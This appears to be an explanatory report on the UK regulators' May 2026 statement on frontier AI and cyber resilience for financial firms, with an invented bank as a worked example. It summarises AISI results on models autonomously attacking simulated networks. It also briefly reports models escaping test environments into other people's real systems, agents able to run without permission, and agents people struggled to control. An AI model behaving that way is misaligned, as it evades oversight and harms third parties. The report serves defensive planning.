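# What the UK's May 2026 statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience asks of financial firms

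## What the statement says and the rules it rests on

On 15 May 2026 HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the statement concerns their use in cyber attacks by criminals or hostile states. The authorities want regulated financial firms, such as banks, insurers and payment companies, to plan for these attacks. They want the same from financial market infrastructures (FMIs), the shared systems that connect those firms, such as payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories. The statement uses "firms" to cover both groups.

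The statement is about a page long. It names no AI model or company, and it sets no deadline or target that firms could measure themselves against. The authorities say in a footnote that they do not intend to introduce new expectations. Most of the substance is therefore in the operational resilience rules they cite and the guidance they refer firms to.

### Four security terms

Suppose a bank lets customers upload a passport scan through its website. The program that receives the file should accept only images, but because of a programmer's mistake it also accepts a file of commands, which the bank's server then carries out. The mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in software or its set-up. An attacker who works out how to write a file that takes advantage of it has an exploit.

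When the maker of the upload program learns of the mistake, it releases a patch, a corrected version that rejects everything except images. The patch protects the bank only once the bank has installed it. If the maker no longer supports the program, the bank is running an "end-of-life" system and will not get a patch.

A firm's attack surface is everything in its systems that an attacker could reach and try to use. Besides the upload page, it includes the login page, staff email, the connection to a supplier and perhaps a forgotten test server. A bank can shrink its attack surface without a patch, for instance by switching off the forgotten server.

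### From the warning to the requests

The version on the FCA's website opens with a warning from the authorities, who judge that current frontier AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do it faster, at greater scale and for less money. The text contains no test results to support this. The authorities expect the risk to grow as more advanced models appear, and say that firms that have "underinvested in core cyber security fundamentals" are likely to become steadily more exposed.

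The statement then covers five areas for action: governance and strategy, vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery. Each area gets a short paragraph or two, most of which contain more than one request, so the table lists the requests separately, with the authorities' own verb for each. In the table, "open-source software" means software whose code anyone may read and reuse, and a "library" is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs.

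| Area | Request | Exact strength | Section that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards and senior management sufficiently understand frontier AI risks | "should ensure" | What boards and senior managers have to decide |
| Governance and strategy | Investment and resourcing decisions reflect the threat, including exposure from end-of-life systems | "should" | What boards and senior managers have to decide |
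| Governance and strategy | Check whether the firm has appropriate insurance | "should also consider" | What boards and senior managers have to decide |
| Vulnerabilities | Sort, rank, risk-assess and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and at scale, with automation where appropriate, while limiting the operational risks of doing so | "should be able to" | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster |
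| Third parties | Manage frontier AI cyber risks from suppliers and supply chains, including open-source software | "should" | Managing suppliers and open-source software |
| Third parties | Identify, monitor and manage outside applications, libraries and services in the firm's networks | "should have the capabilities to" | Managing suppliers and open-source software |
| Third parties | Deal at scale with vulnerabilities that third parties identify | "should be prepared to" | Managing suppliers and open-source software |
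| Protection | Reduce the attack surface, and limit the likelihood and impact of attacks, through access management, network security and data protection | "should enable firms to" | Limiting what an attacker can reach |
| Protection | Adopt automated and AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to the attacks | "should consider" | Using automated and AI-enabled defences |
| Response and recovery | Respond to disruption and recover from it quickly | "should be able to" | Responding to an attack and recovering from it |
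| Response and recovery | Study the regulators' October 2025 paper on effective practices | "should read and consider" | Responding to an attack and recovering from it |
| Further information | Keep up to date with publications from two bodies, CMORG and the NCSC | "should also" | What the statement says and the rules it rests on |

The statement never uses the word "must", and the authorities do not define the different forms of "should" they use, though some of the differences matter. "Should be able to" describes a capability, so a bank that has never suffered a serious attack can still fall short, and it will learn that only by testing itself. "Should consider" leaves a firm free to consider a measure and decline it. The authorities use it for insurance and automated defences, both of which cost money and may suit some firms badly. Read literally, the first protection request differs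 from the others because it describes what good access management ought to achieve without directing firms to do anything, though a firm would be unwise to treat it as optional.

The statement's firmest wording comes before the five areas. The authorities write that firms "need to take action to plan for and mitigate" the risks, and that it is "essential" for them to have effective capabilities to protect, detect, contain and respond. Detection has no heading of its own among the five areas, so a firm that used them as a checklist could easily miss it.

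The qualification about operational risks in the vulnerabilities request also matters. A patch changes working software, and a bank that rushes the change can take down the service it was meant to protect. Financial firms have good reason to be cautious about changing their systems, even though the authorities are asking them to act quickly.

### The bodies behind the statement

The authorities warn that malicious use of AI threatens firms' safety and soundness, their customers, market integrity and financial stability. This list roughly follows how the UK divides up financial regulation.

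The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) regulates banks and insurers for safety and soundness, meaning whether a firm can stay in business and meet its obligations. The PRA is part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, so the statement is also the PRA's even though the title doesn't name it. The Bank also supervises FMIs. The FCA regulates conduct, which covers how firms treat customers and the integrity of markets. Many firms answer to both the PRA and the FCA. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, gives banks, building societies and insurers as the main examples of these "dual-regulated" firms.

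The PRA's chief executive sits on the FCA's board, and the FCA's chief executive sits on the committee that governs the PRA, according to the *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* (2026).

Another part of the Bank, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), is responsible for financial stability. Its main task, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), is to identify, monitor and act on systemic risks, which could spread from one firm or market to the rest. An attack that stops one small bank's payments for a day is mostly a matter for the PRA and the FCA, but the FPC has reason to worry if the attack exploited a flaw in software that thirty banks use.

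HM Treasury is the government's finance ministry. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) loosely calls all three issuers "the Regulators", but the Treasury does not supervise individual firms. It influences the sector through policy and law. It sends the PRA's governing committee a letter with the government's economic policy recommendations, and it can designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. The law firm BCLP reported in *Cyber resilience in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury was preparing to use that power on major technology providers.

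The statement refers firms to two further bodies for help. One is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, which gives practical advice and does not regulate finance. The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) points to four NCSC resources: one on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", one on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, a list of ten questions to ask before using AI models to look for vulnerabilities, and general guidance on vulnerability management.

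UK financial firms and the authorities work together on resilience through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England co-chairs. CMORG has had an AI Taskforce since 2024, set up because the rapid adoption of generative AI seemed to pose risks to the whole sector. The authorities say in the statement that they will keep discussing frontier AI with the industry through CMORG. CMORG's guidance is probably the first place to look for more detail than the one-page statement gives, because people who run banks' systems help write it.

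### The operational resilience rules

The authorities tell firms to act "in line with our operational resilience rules and expectations". Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to its services. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank issued joint rules on it in 2021, after a discussion paper in 2018 and a consultation in 2019. Mondaq's *Final joint FCA, PRA and BoE rules and guidance* describes their aim as helping firms to "prevent, adapt, respond to, recover and learn from operational disruptions".

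The rules cover every kind of disruption, including floods, botched software upgrades, supplier bankruptcies and cyber attacks. They assume that some disruption will happen whatever a firm does, so they focus on how long its customers and the rest of the financial system could manage without a given service. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022), the supervisory statement setting out its expectations, gives the interconnectedness of the financial system as one reason for the rules. The PRA also wants a proportionate minimum standard that gives firms an incentive to prepare and invest before anything goes wrong.

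An invented example shows how the steps work. Tarn Bank is a mid-sized bank with a million and a half customers.

Tarn first names its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers, or threaten the firm, markets or financial stability. A service is something that a person or business outside the bank receives, so the mobile app and the IT department don't count. Tarn's list includes sending payments from a current account, but not ordering a replacement chequebook, because customers can wait for one.

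Tarn then sets an impact tolerance for payments, which is the maximum disruption to the service that it considers tolerable and always includes a time limit. Tarn's managers assume that payments have already stopped and ask when the harm would become intolerable. They conclude that most customers could cope for a few hours, but that after half a day some would miss rent, house purchases would start to fall through, and small businesses would be unable to pay their staff. The managers set the limit at 12 hours.

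Tarn is a dual-regulated bank, and JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* notes that such firms may have to set different tolerances for the FCA and the PRA because the two regulators have different concerns. Twelve hours without payments would hurt Tarn's customers but would not endanger the bank. Its managers think that after two days depositors would begin to move their money elsewhere for good, so they set a tolerance of 48 hours for the PRA.

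Duration alone can also be a misleading measure of harm, because 11 hours without payments does far less damage on a quiet Sunday than on payday. The most mature firms have therefore looked at measures such as the value and volume of the business affected, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), which summarises the October 2025 practices. Tarn adds a second limit, allowing no more than 50,000 payments to be delayed until the next day.

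Tarn next traces a single payment from the customer to the recipient's account and maps everything it depends on. The map includes the app, the login system, an outside company's fraud-screening service, the ledger that records balances, the gateway to the national payment system, and the cloud provider that hosts half of these systems. It also includes people. Tarn finds that only two employees know how to rebuild the ledger, and that the ledger runs on an operating system whose maker no longer supplies patches. Neither fact was a secret, but nobody had noticed that the whole payment service depended on both.

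Tarn then tests itself against its tolerances. The PRA's *Operational Resilience*, the policy statement that introduced its rules, requires firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe" but plausible scenarios. For FMIs the word is "extreme", which makes sense because the failure of a payment system stops payments at every bank that relies on it. Tarn chooses a scenario in which an attacker gets in through the gateway and scrambles the ledger. In a rehearsal, staff need 4 hours to notice the attack and cut off the affected systems, 8 hours to rebuild the servers, and 18 hours to restore and check the data. The total is 30 hours, so Tarn would meet its 48-hour tolerance but miss its 12-hour one by 18 hours.

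A firm that fails its own test has to act on the result. Tarn pays for clean standby servers, which cut the rebuilding from 8 hours to 2, and for a separate, regularly checked copy of the ledger, which cuts the data work from 18 hours to 5. The new total is 11 hours. Tarn also trains two more people to rebuild the ledger.

Finally, Tarn writes a self-assessment. It records which services the bank chose and why, the tolerances, the map, the tests, the weaknesses they revealed, and what Tarn has done or plans to do about them. The board approves the document, and supervisors may ask to see it. The regulators drew the October 2025 practices from firms' self-assessments, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025).

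None of these steps mentions AI, and the authorities did not have to change the rules to cover frontier AI. But the range of scenarios that a bank can call plausible has changed. Tarn's test assumed one attacker and one way in. In the statement, the authorities warn that frontier AI models can rapidly find a "potentially large number of vulnerabilities" across a firm's systems and help someone exploit them. If Tarn repeated the rehearsal with three ways in at once, noticing and cutting off the attack might take 8 hours instead of 4. Recovery would then take 15 hours, putting Tarn outside its tolerance again even though its systems were as good as they had been the month before.

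In addition to their own limits, the largest firms are subject to the FPC's tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement across the whole system. Settlement is the final exchange of money and securities after a trade. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that the Bank and the PRA wrote to firms after the test, advising systemic firms to consider this tolerance and how their own decisions during a disruption could affect financial stability. For example, a large bank that disconnects from a payment system to contain an attack may protect its own customers but leave other banks waiting for money they expected that afternoon.

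### The main documents by date

- **20 October 2025:** The Bank, the PRA and the FCA publish the October 2025 practices, under the title *Effective practices* (2025), on responding to cyber attacks and recovering from them.
- **14 May 2026:** CMORG holds a webinar on reducing the risks from frontier AI.
- **15 May 2026:** HM Treasury, the Bank and the FCA publish the joint statement.
- **June 2026:** CMORG publishes *Firm Guidance for Frontier AI*, the subject of Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026).
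- **7 July 2026:** The FPC publishes a *Financial Stability Report* in which, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026), it tells firms to act on the May statement.
- **19 November 2026:** The Bank, the PRA and the FCA open a consultation on draft cyber guidance, which closes on 26 February 2027.
- **19 November 2026:** The same three bodies publish the November 2026 AI practices, a non-binding paper on managing AI-related cyber risk that, as Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) notes, is not part of the consultation.

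## The threat that firms are told to plan for

The authorities' opening warning makes four claims about current frontier AI models, on their skill, speed, scale and cost. Most of the good public evidence on these claims comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI models. AISI's evidence strongly supported the claim about speed when the authorities published the statement in May. The claim about skill went somewhat beyond the evidence at the time, though AISI's December results have closed much of the gap. As of December, AISI's simulated networks still had no human defenders, an important difference from a bank that employs them.

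### What AISI found in spring 2026

AISI uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model gets one vulnerable system and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from it. A cyber range is a whole simulated network. The model starts at one point in the network and must reach a stated goal, which can take dozens of steps across several machines, and it has to recover whenever something fails.

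One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from a first look around the network to full control. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

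Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute then received a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the institute, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, from the US company OpenAI, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview improved without a new product launch, so a bank that reviews the threat only when an AI company announces a model could miss an improvement this large.

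Both ranges were much easier to attack than a well-run bank. The model started with access to the network, which had no human defenders or defensive software. Setting off an alarm had no consequences, whereas at a real bank an alarm partway through the attack might prompt someone to disconnect the machine. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. However, AISI capped the amount of text each model could process, and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker who could pay for more processing might have done better.

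For whole attacks, these results don't really support the claim of "exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". AISI's 20-hour estimate assumes that a competent human would finish, but the first version of Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten.

The claim is much stronger for short, self-contained tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that involved working out how a program operates without seeing its original code. A human expert took around 12 hours on the same task, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

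AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is hard to know because AISI had only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

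Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it shouldn't reassure banks, because it means two companies had a model this capable.

The FPC considered the same tests in July and concluded that they did not show models carrying out "fully autonomous, reliable, undetected attacks against well-defended real-world targets", according to the Bank of England's report. The FPC also cited METR, a research non-profit, which had found in May that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the means to start running without permission, but could not do so robustly. METR was not testing cyber attacks, so its finding was only indirect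 evidence that models still struggled to work covertly and reliably for long periods. The FPC told firms not to assume that these limits would last.

### The December 2026 result

Some of the limits lasted less than five months. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way through for models to find.

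AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The models received one goal, to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and no instructions on how to reach it.

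OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the range. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, which suggests that the range was hard by that summer's standards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

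GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, or about $11 an hour, which is below the UK's minimum wage. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. These figures support the authorities' claim on cost more strongly than any evidence available in May. They are also relevant to scale, because an attacker who can afford one run can probably afford fifty. They are weaker evidence on speed, because AISI has no human completion time for Zero Energy to compare them with. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some press coverage compared two different tasks when it set the five-hour run against the five months AISI spent building the range.

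AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Banks can no longer assume that a model will only try techniques their security staff have read about.

Several of the test's conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking.
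- No security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack.
- A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked any patches issued since the start of September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

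A bank that installs updates every three months could easily be missing patches too, so their absence from the test network is a weaker reason to discount the results than it may seem. Other test conditions could have helped or hindered the models. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or clutter from old systems, so the models had less to search but also fewer weak points to find. They also had no internet access. A human expert steering the model, or a bigger budget, might have improved the results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling".

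Only part of the FPC's July finding still holds. "Autonomous" and "reliable" no longer look like obstacles, because models succeeded in all 23 completed runs without human help. "Well-defended" is less clear, because Zero Energy had strong preventive controls but no security team, and the set-up mistake made one way in easier. "Undetected" and "real-world" still stand as limits, because AISI did not test whether the models could avoid a security team, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. Firms can no longer rely on the FPC's July statement that the simulated companies which models had beaten were undefended.

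Irregular, which also evaluates AI models for cyber risk, scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, but the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's set-up mistake may explain some of the difference. If the evasion score is a fair guide, a bank still has an advantage in monitoring, even over a model that can get through its other defences.

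AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of the company's scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the day they came out. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says in summary that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

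### How an attack does harm

A single intrusion can harm a firm's safety and soundness, its customers, market integrity and financial stability, each in a different way. For example, an attacker could break into Tarn Bank, the invented bank with a 12-hour limit on payment outages, scramble its ledger and copy its customer records.

Tarn's safety and soundness suffer because it has to pay for repairs and compensate customers while its income falls. The bigger danger is that customers may lose confidence and withdraw their money if the bank cannot show them their balances for several days. If Tarn holds £6 billion in deposits and customers withdraw a tenth of it in a week, it has to find £600 million, but most of its money is tied up in mortgages that it cannot call in. Even a profitable bank can get into serious trouble within days this way. Tarn's managers set a separate 48-hour tolerance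 for the PRA with this kind of loss of confidence in mind.

Customers feel the attack sooner. Those with savings at another bank can manage for a day or two, but those with only one account may be unable to buy food or pay rent. Fraudsters can still use the stolen dates of birth and account histories months after Tarn has restored its service.

Market integrity means, roughly, that prices are not manipulated and nobody trades on information they should not have. Tarn has little effect on it, but a firm that advises on company takeovers matters a lot. An attacker who copies that firm's files could buy shares in a takeover target before the bid is announced, at the expense of whoever sells them. A frontier AI model makes this more practical because it can read thousands of stolen documents overnight and pick out the few worth trading on. An attacker could also alter trading records so that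 two firms disagree about who owns what, and each might stop dealing with the other until they resolve it.

Financial stability is at risk when the damage spreads beyond one firm. Bankers were already worried about this before the latest models appeared. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named cyber attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% ranked it first.

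### The FPC's three scenarios

In July the FPC set out three ways in which frontier AI could affect the financial system, without giving probabilities. Which one comes about depends on how much better the models get at attacking, how quickly malicious actors get hold of them, and how quickly firms adapt.

| Scenario | Models and attackers | Firms and suppliers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attacking ability does not improve rapidly or spread rapidly | The major ones find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them at scale | Constant patching causes outages, and firms come to depend on a few AI companies |
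| Alternative case | Models improve, but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own at scale | Large firms and suppliers adapt, and many smaller ones lag behind | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits many firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly and attackers get them quickly | They adapt too slowly, and unfixed weaknesses pile up | Attackers hit several firms together, disrupting payments, trading, clearing and settlement |

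In all three scenarios, even the best, the FPC expects firms to patch much more often and more urgently, causing more mistakes and outages. A bank could therefore suffer a serious disruption because of frontier AI without anyone attacking it.

An attack on a supplier can also disrupt a bank's payments. Tarn sends every payment through an outside company's fraud-screening service. Suppose thirty banks use the same company, and it discovers an intruder and switches off its systems as a precaution. None of the banks has been attacked, but all of them must decide within minutes whether to send payments unscreened or stop sending them. The supplier was probably right to switch off its systems, but doing so has caused a national payments problem.

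The same can happen through a power or telephone network. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack would also affect banks' loans, because a manufacturer that cannot operate for a fortnight may miss its repayments.

In the worst case, attackers would exploit the same weakness at many firms in one week, and the supplier of the faulty software might not have enough engineers to help every affected firm. Some firms would install patches that nobody had properly tested. The FPC also worries that depositors and trading partners who can't tell how far an attack has spread may pull back from healthy firms.

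These scenarios affect the exercises that firms already have to run. The FPC thinks frontier AI may "move the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible disruption, by making faster, larger and simultaneous failures more credible. Tarn therefore has good reason to rerun its rehearsal with several entry points.

### How soon attackers get these models

For now, the most capable models are "closed-weight". A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The company behind a closed-weight model keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can use the model only through the company's service, where it can refuse requests and watch for misuse. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that OpenAI vets anyone who wants broader access for security work. A criminal with an ordinary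 account should therefore get much less help than AISI did.

The FPC expects such barriers to delay misuse but not prevent it. Safeguards are not fully reliable, weights can leak, and the cost of running a model keeps falling. Criminals may also wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Bank of England's July report cites evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that their safeguards are often easy to remove. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous before they match the best closed models.

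A firm can use the lag to estimate roughly when open-weight models will match a given frontier model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, so an open-weight model of similar ability would be due between early August and early December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its open-weight equivalent would be due between mid-March and mid-July 2027. The lag may change, and cyber ability may not spread at the same rate as other abilities. But Tarn would be unwise to approve a two-year security programme that assumes only responsible companies will have such models when the programme ends.

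In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This was a forecast by agencies with access to secret intelligence, and they were rather vague about what the transformation would involve. AISI's December result fits their timetable for what models can do, but it is less clear whether the timetable also holds for actual attacks.

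### Attacks so far

The expected surge in attacks did not come in the first months after the Five Eyes warning. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by late September, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got outside their test environments during security tests and into real systems that belonged to other people. These systems were not well defended, and the models mostly used basic methods such as logging in with exposed passwords.

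On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. At the time, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

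Both November statements could be true. Attackers may be using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total. Incident reports also take time to reach the NCSC.

The attackers in these cases mostly don't seem to be using anything like GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the NCSC, they combine software that security testers wrote for legitimate work with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the NCSC thinks established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The software lets attackers persist at low cost, as it searches exhaustively, learns from its failures and runs without breaks. It can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

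This supports the authorities' warning in May that firms which had neglected the basics would become steadily more exposed. It also means firms face two different threats. The first is already here: attacks that cost little to run and can continue without a break, but are not especially sophisticated. Defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to spot. The second is an attacker with a model that can do original research on a hardened network. So far, the public evidence for that comes from tests.

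The FPC updated its assessment on 26 November, five days before AISI published the Zero Energy result. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report*, it judged that cyber and operational risks were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cited more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which people had struggled to control agents. It also thought AI was tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers, and these closer ties are the main danger in its alternative scenario.

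The best case from July now looks unlikely because it required that attacking ability not improve rapidly, and between July and November OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it. The alternative case depends on models remaining unable to attack well-defended targets reliably and at scale, and AISI has not yet run the test with active defenders that would show whether this holds. Tarn can decide how quickly it adapts, though it cannot influence how quickly models improve or spread. The FPC expects many smaller firms to find adapting quickly particularly hard because they have fewer security staff and less money to pay for faster fixes, even though their systems are often simpler.

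## What boards and senior managers have to decide

Tarn's security staff can warn that the bank is exposed, but only the board and senior managers can increase the security budget or decide to suspend customers' payments for an evening. The statement has only four sentences on the role of boards and senior managers. It asks them to understand frontier AI risks well enough, ensure that spending reflects the threat, attend to end-of-life systems and check their insurance.

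### What counts as sufficient understanding

In the statement on the FCA's website, the authorities don't define "sufficient", but they say that boards and senior managers need the understanding in order to set direction and oversee how control functions manage risks. Control functions are the teams that check the rest of the firm, such as risk management, compliance and internal audit. On this reading, directors need to know enough to choose between two spending plans and to notice when a risk report doesn't answer the question they asked, but they don't need to know how an exploit works.

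*Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of corporate directors thought board members needed cybersecurity expertise. One expert on the board can press the head of security on a vague answer, but the other directors may then leave the subject to that expert, who has only one vote on the budget.

"Frontier AI risks" may cover more than attacks by outsiders. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the FCA may also be worried about AI behaving in unforeseen ways and creating new vulnerabilities or worsening old ones. A bank that lets an AI model search the bank's systems for flaws would therefore have a risk to explain to its board even if nobody attacks it.

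After the statement, the FCA reviewed how firms were using and preparing for frontier AI models with cyber abilities, and published questions for firms to consider. They are not new expectations, but several would work well in a boardroom. A board with sufficient understanding should be able to answer questions like these, the last four of which adapt points from the FCA's review:

- Which single system, if an attacker took it over, would stop an important business service?
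- Which systems no longer get patches, and who agreed to keep running them?
- Who can take a service offline at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and has that person ever practised?
- When did somebody last try to defeat the controls the firm relies on, and which ones failed?
- If the number of vulnerabilities found each month tripled, would the work get stuck in checking them, fixing them, testing the fixes or getting approval?
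- Who decides how the firm's own staff use frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities, and what can the model reach?
- Which of the reported vulnerabilities could an attacker really exploit, and which are a problem only in theory?
- How much of what managers say about frontier AI has already happened, how much comes from evidence about this firm's own systems, and how much is speculation?

A good answer usually contains a name, a number or a date. "We follow industry best practice" has none of these.

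Directors can keep spending in proportion by asking which threats are still speculation. The NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had increased, and Tarn's directors could treat that as something that has happened. The bank's failed rehearsal is evidence about its own systems. An attack on Tarn by a model that does original research is still speculation, though AISI's December result makes it reasonable to plan for one.

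### The senior manager who answers for operations and technology

UK regulators approve people individually for the most senior jobs in many financial firms, and each type of job has a number. SMF24, the chief operations function, matters most here, and a firm's chief operating officer often holds it. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) defines it as responsibility for a firm's internal operations and technology. The FCA's *SUP 10C.6B Systems and controls functions* lists cybersecurity, business continuity and outsourcing among the areas it may include.

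The PRA says that a firm's SMF24, if it has one, should hold overall responsibility for implementing the firm's operational resilience policies and for reporting to the board. The FCA expects the holder to have enough expertise and authority to do the job. In one FCA example, a chief operating officer who answers to several directors for different parts of the role, and not to the board itself, does not count as the SMF24. A head of security who reports to a chief operating officer would not normally count either, so the chief operating officer can delegate the security work but remains accountable for it.

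Under the legal "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. A successful attack does not in itself make the SMF24 guilty of misconduct. An SMF24 therefore has good reason to keep a record of what they knew, what they asked for and what the board replied. If Tarn's chief operating officer asks for money to replace a dangerous system and the board refuses, the minutes should record the request and the board's reason for refusing.

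The board cannot delegate everything to the SMF24. According to the PRA, boards are accountable for the choice of important business services, the impact tolerances and the self-assessment, and their leadership is essential in prioritising investment when a firm finds weaknesses. Shepherd describes the regulators' draft cyber guidance of 19 November as advising banks and insurers to adopt board-level responsibility for cyber, though the guidance is meant to clarify existing rules rather than add to them.

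A bank can split the SMF24 role if its structure justifies it, though the PRA does not expect more than three people to hold a part. Tarn splits it between a chief operating officer, who is in charge of business continuity, and an equally senior chief technology officer, who is in charge of IT. If an urgent patch requires the bank to stop payments for three hours, each could reasonably wait for the other to decide, because the technology officer is responsible for the patch and the operating officer for keeping payments running. The PRA wants the division to be "unambiguously clear" in each person's statement of responsibilities, a formal document that the regulators also receive. Tarn rewrites both statements so that the technology officer makes that decision and the operating officer handles the consequences for customers.

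Some firms have no SMF24, because they are small or because the head of each business line runs that line's technology. The FCA says such a firm should divide the responsibilities among its other senior managers if the relevant rules apply to it. Two of those managers could easily each assume that the other is responsible for cybersecurity.

### Systems that will never get another patch

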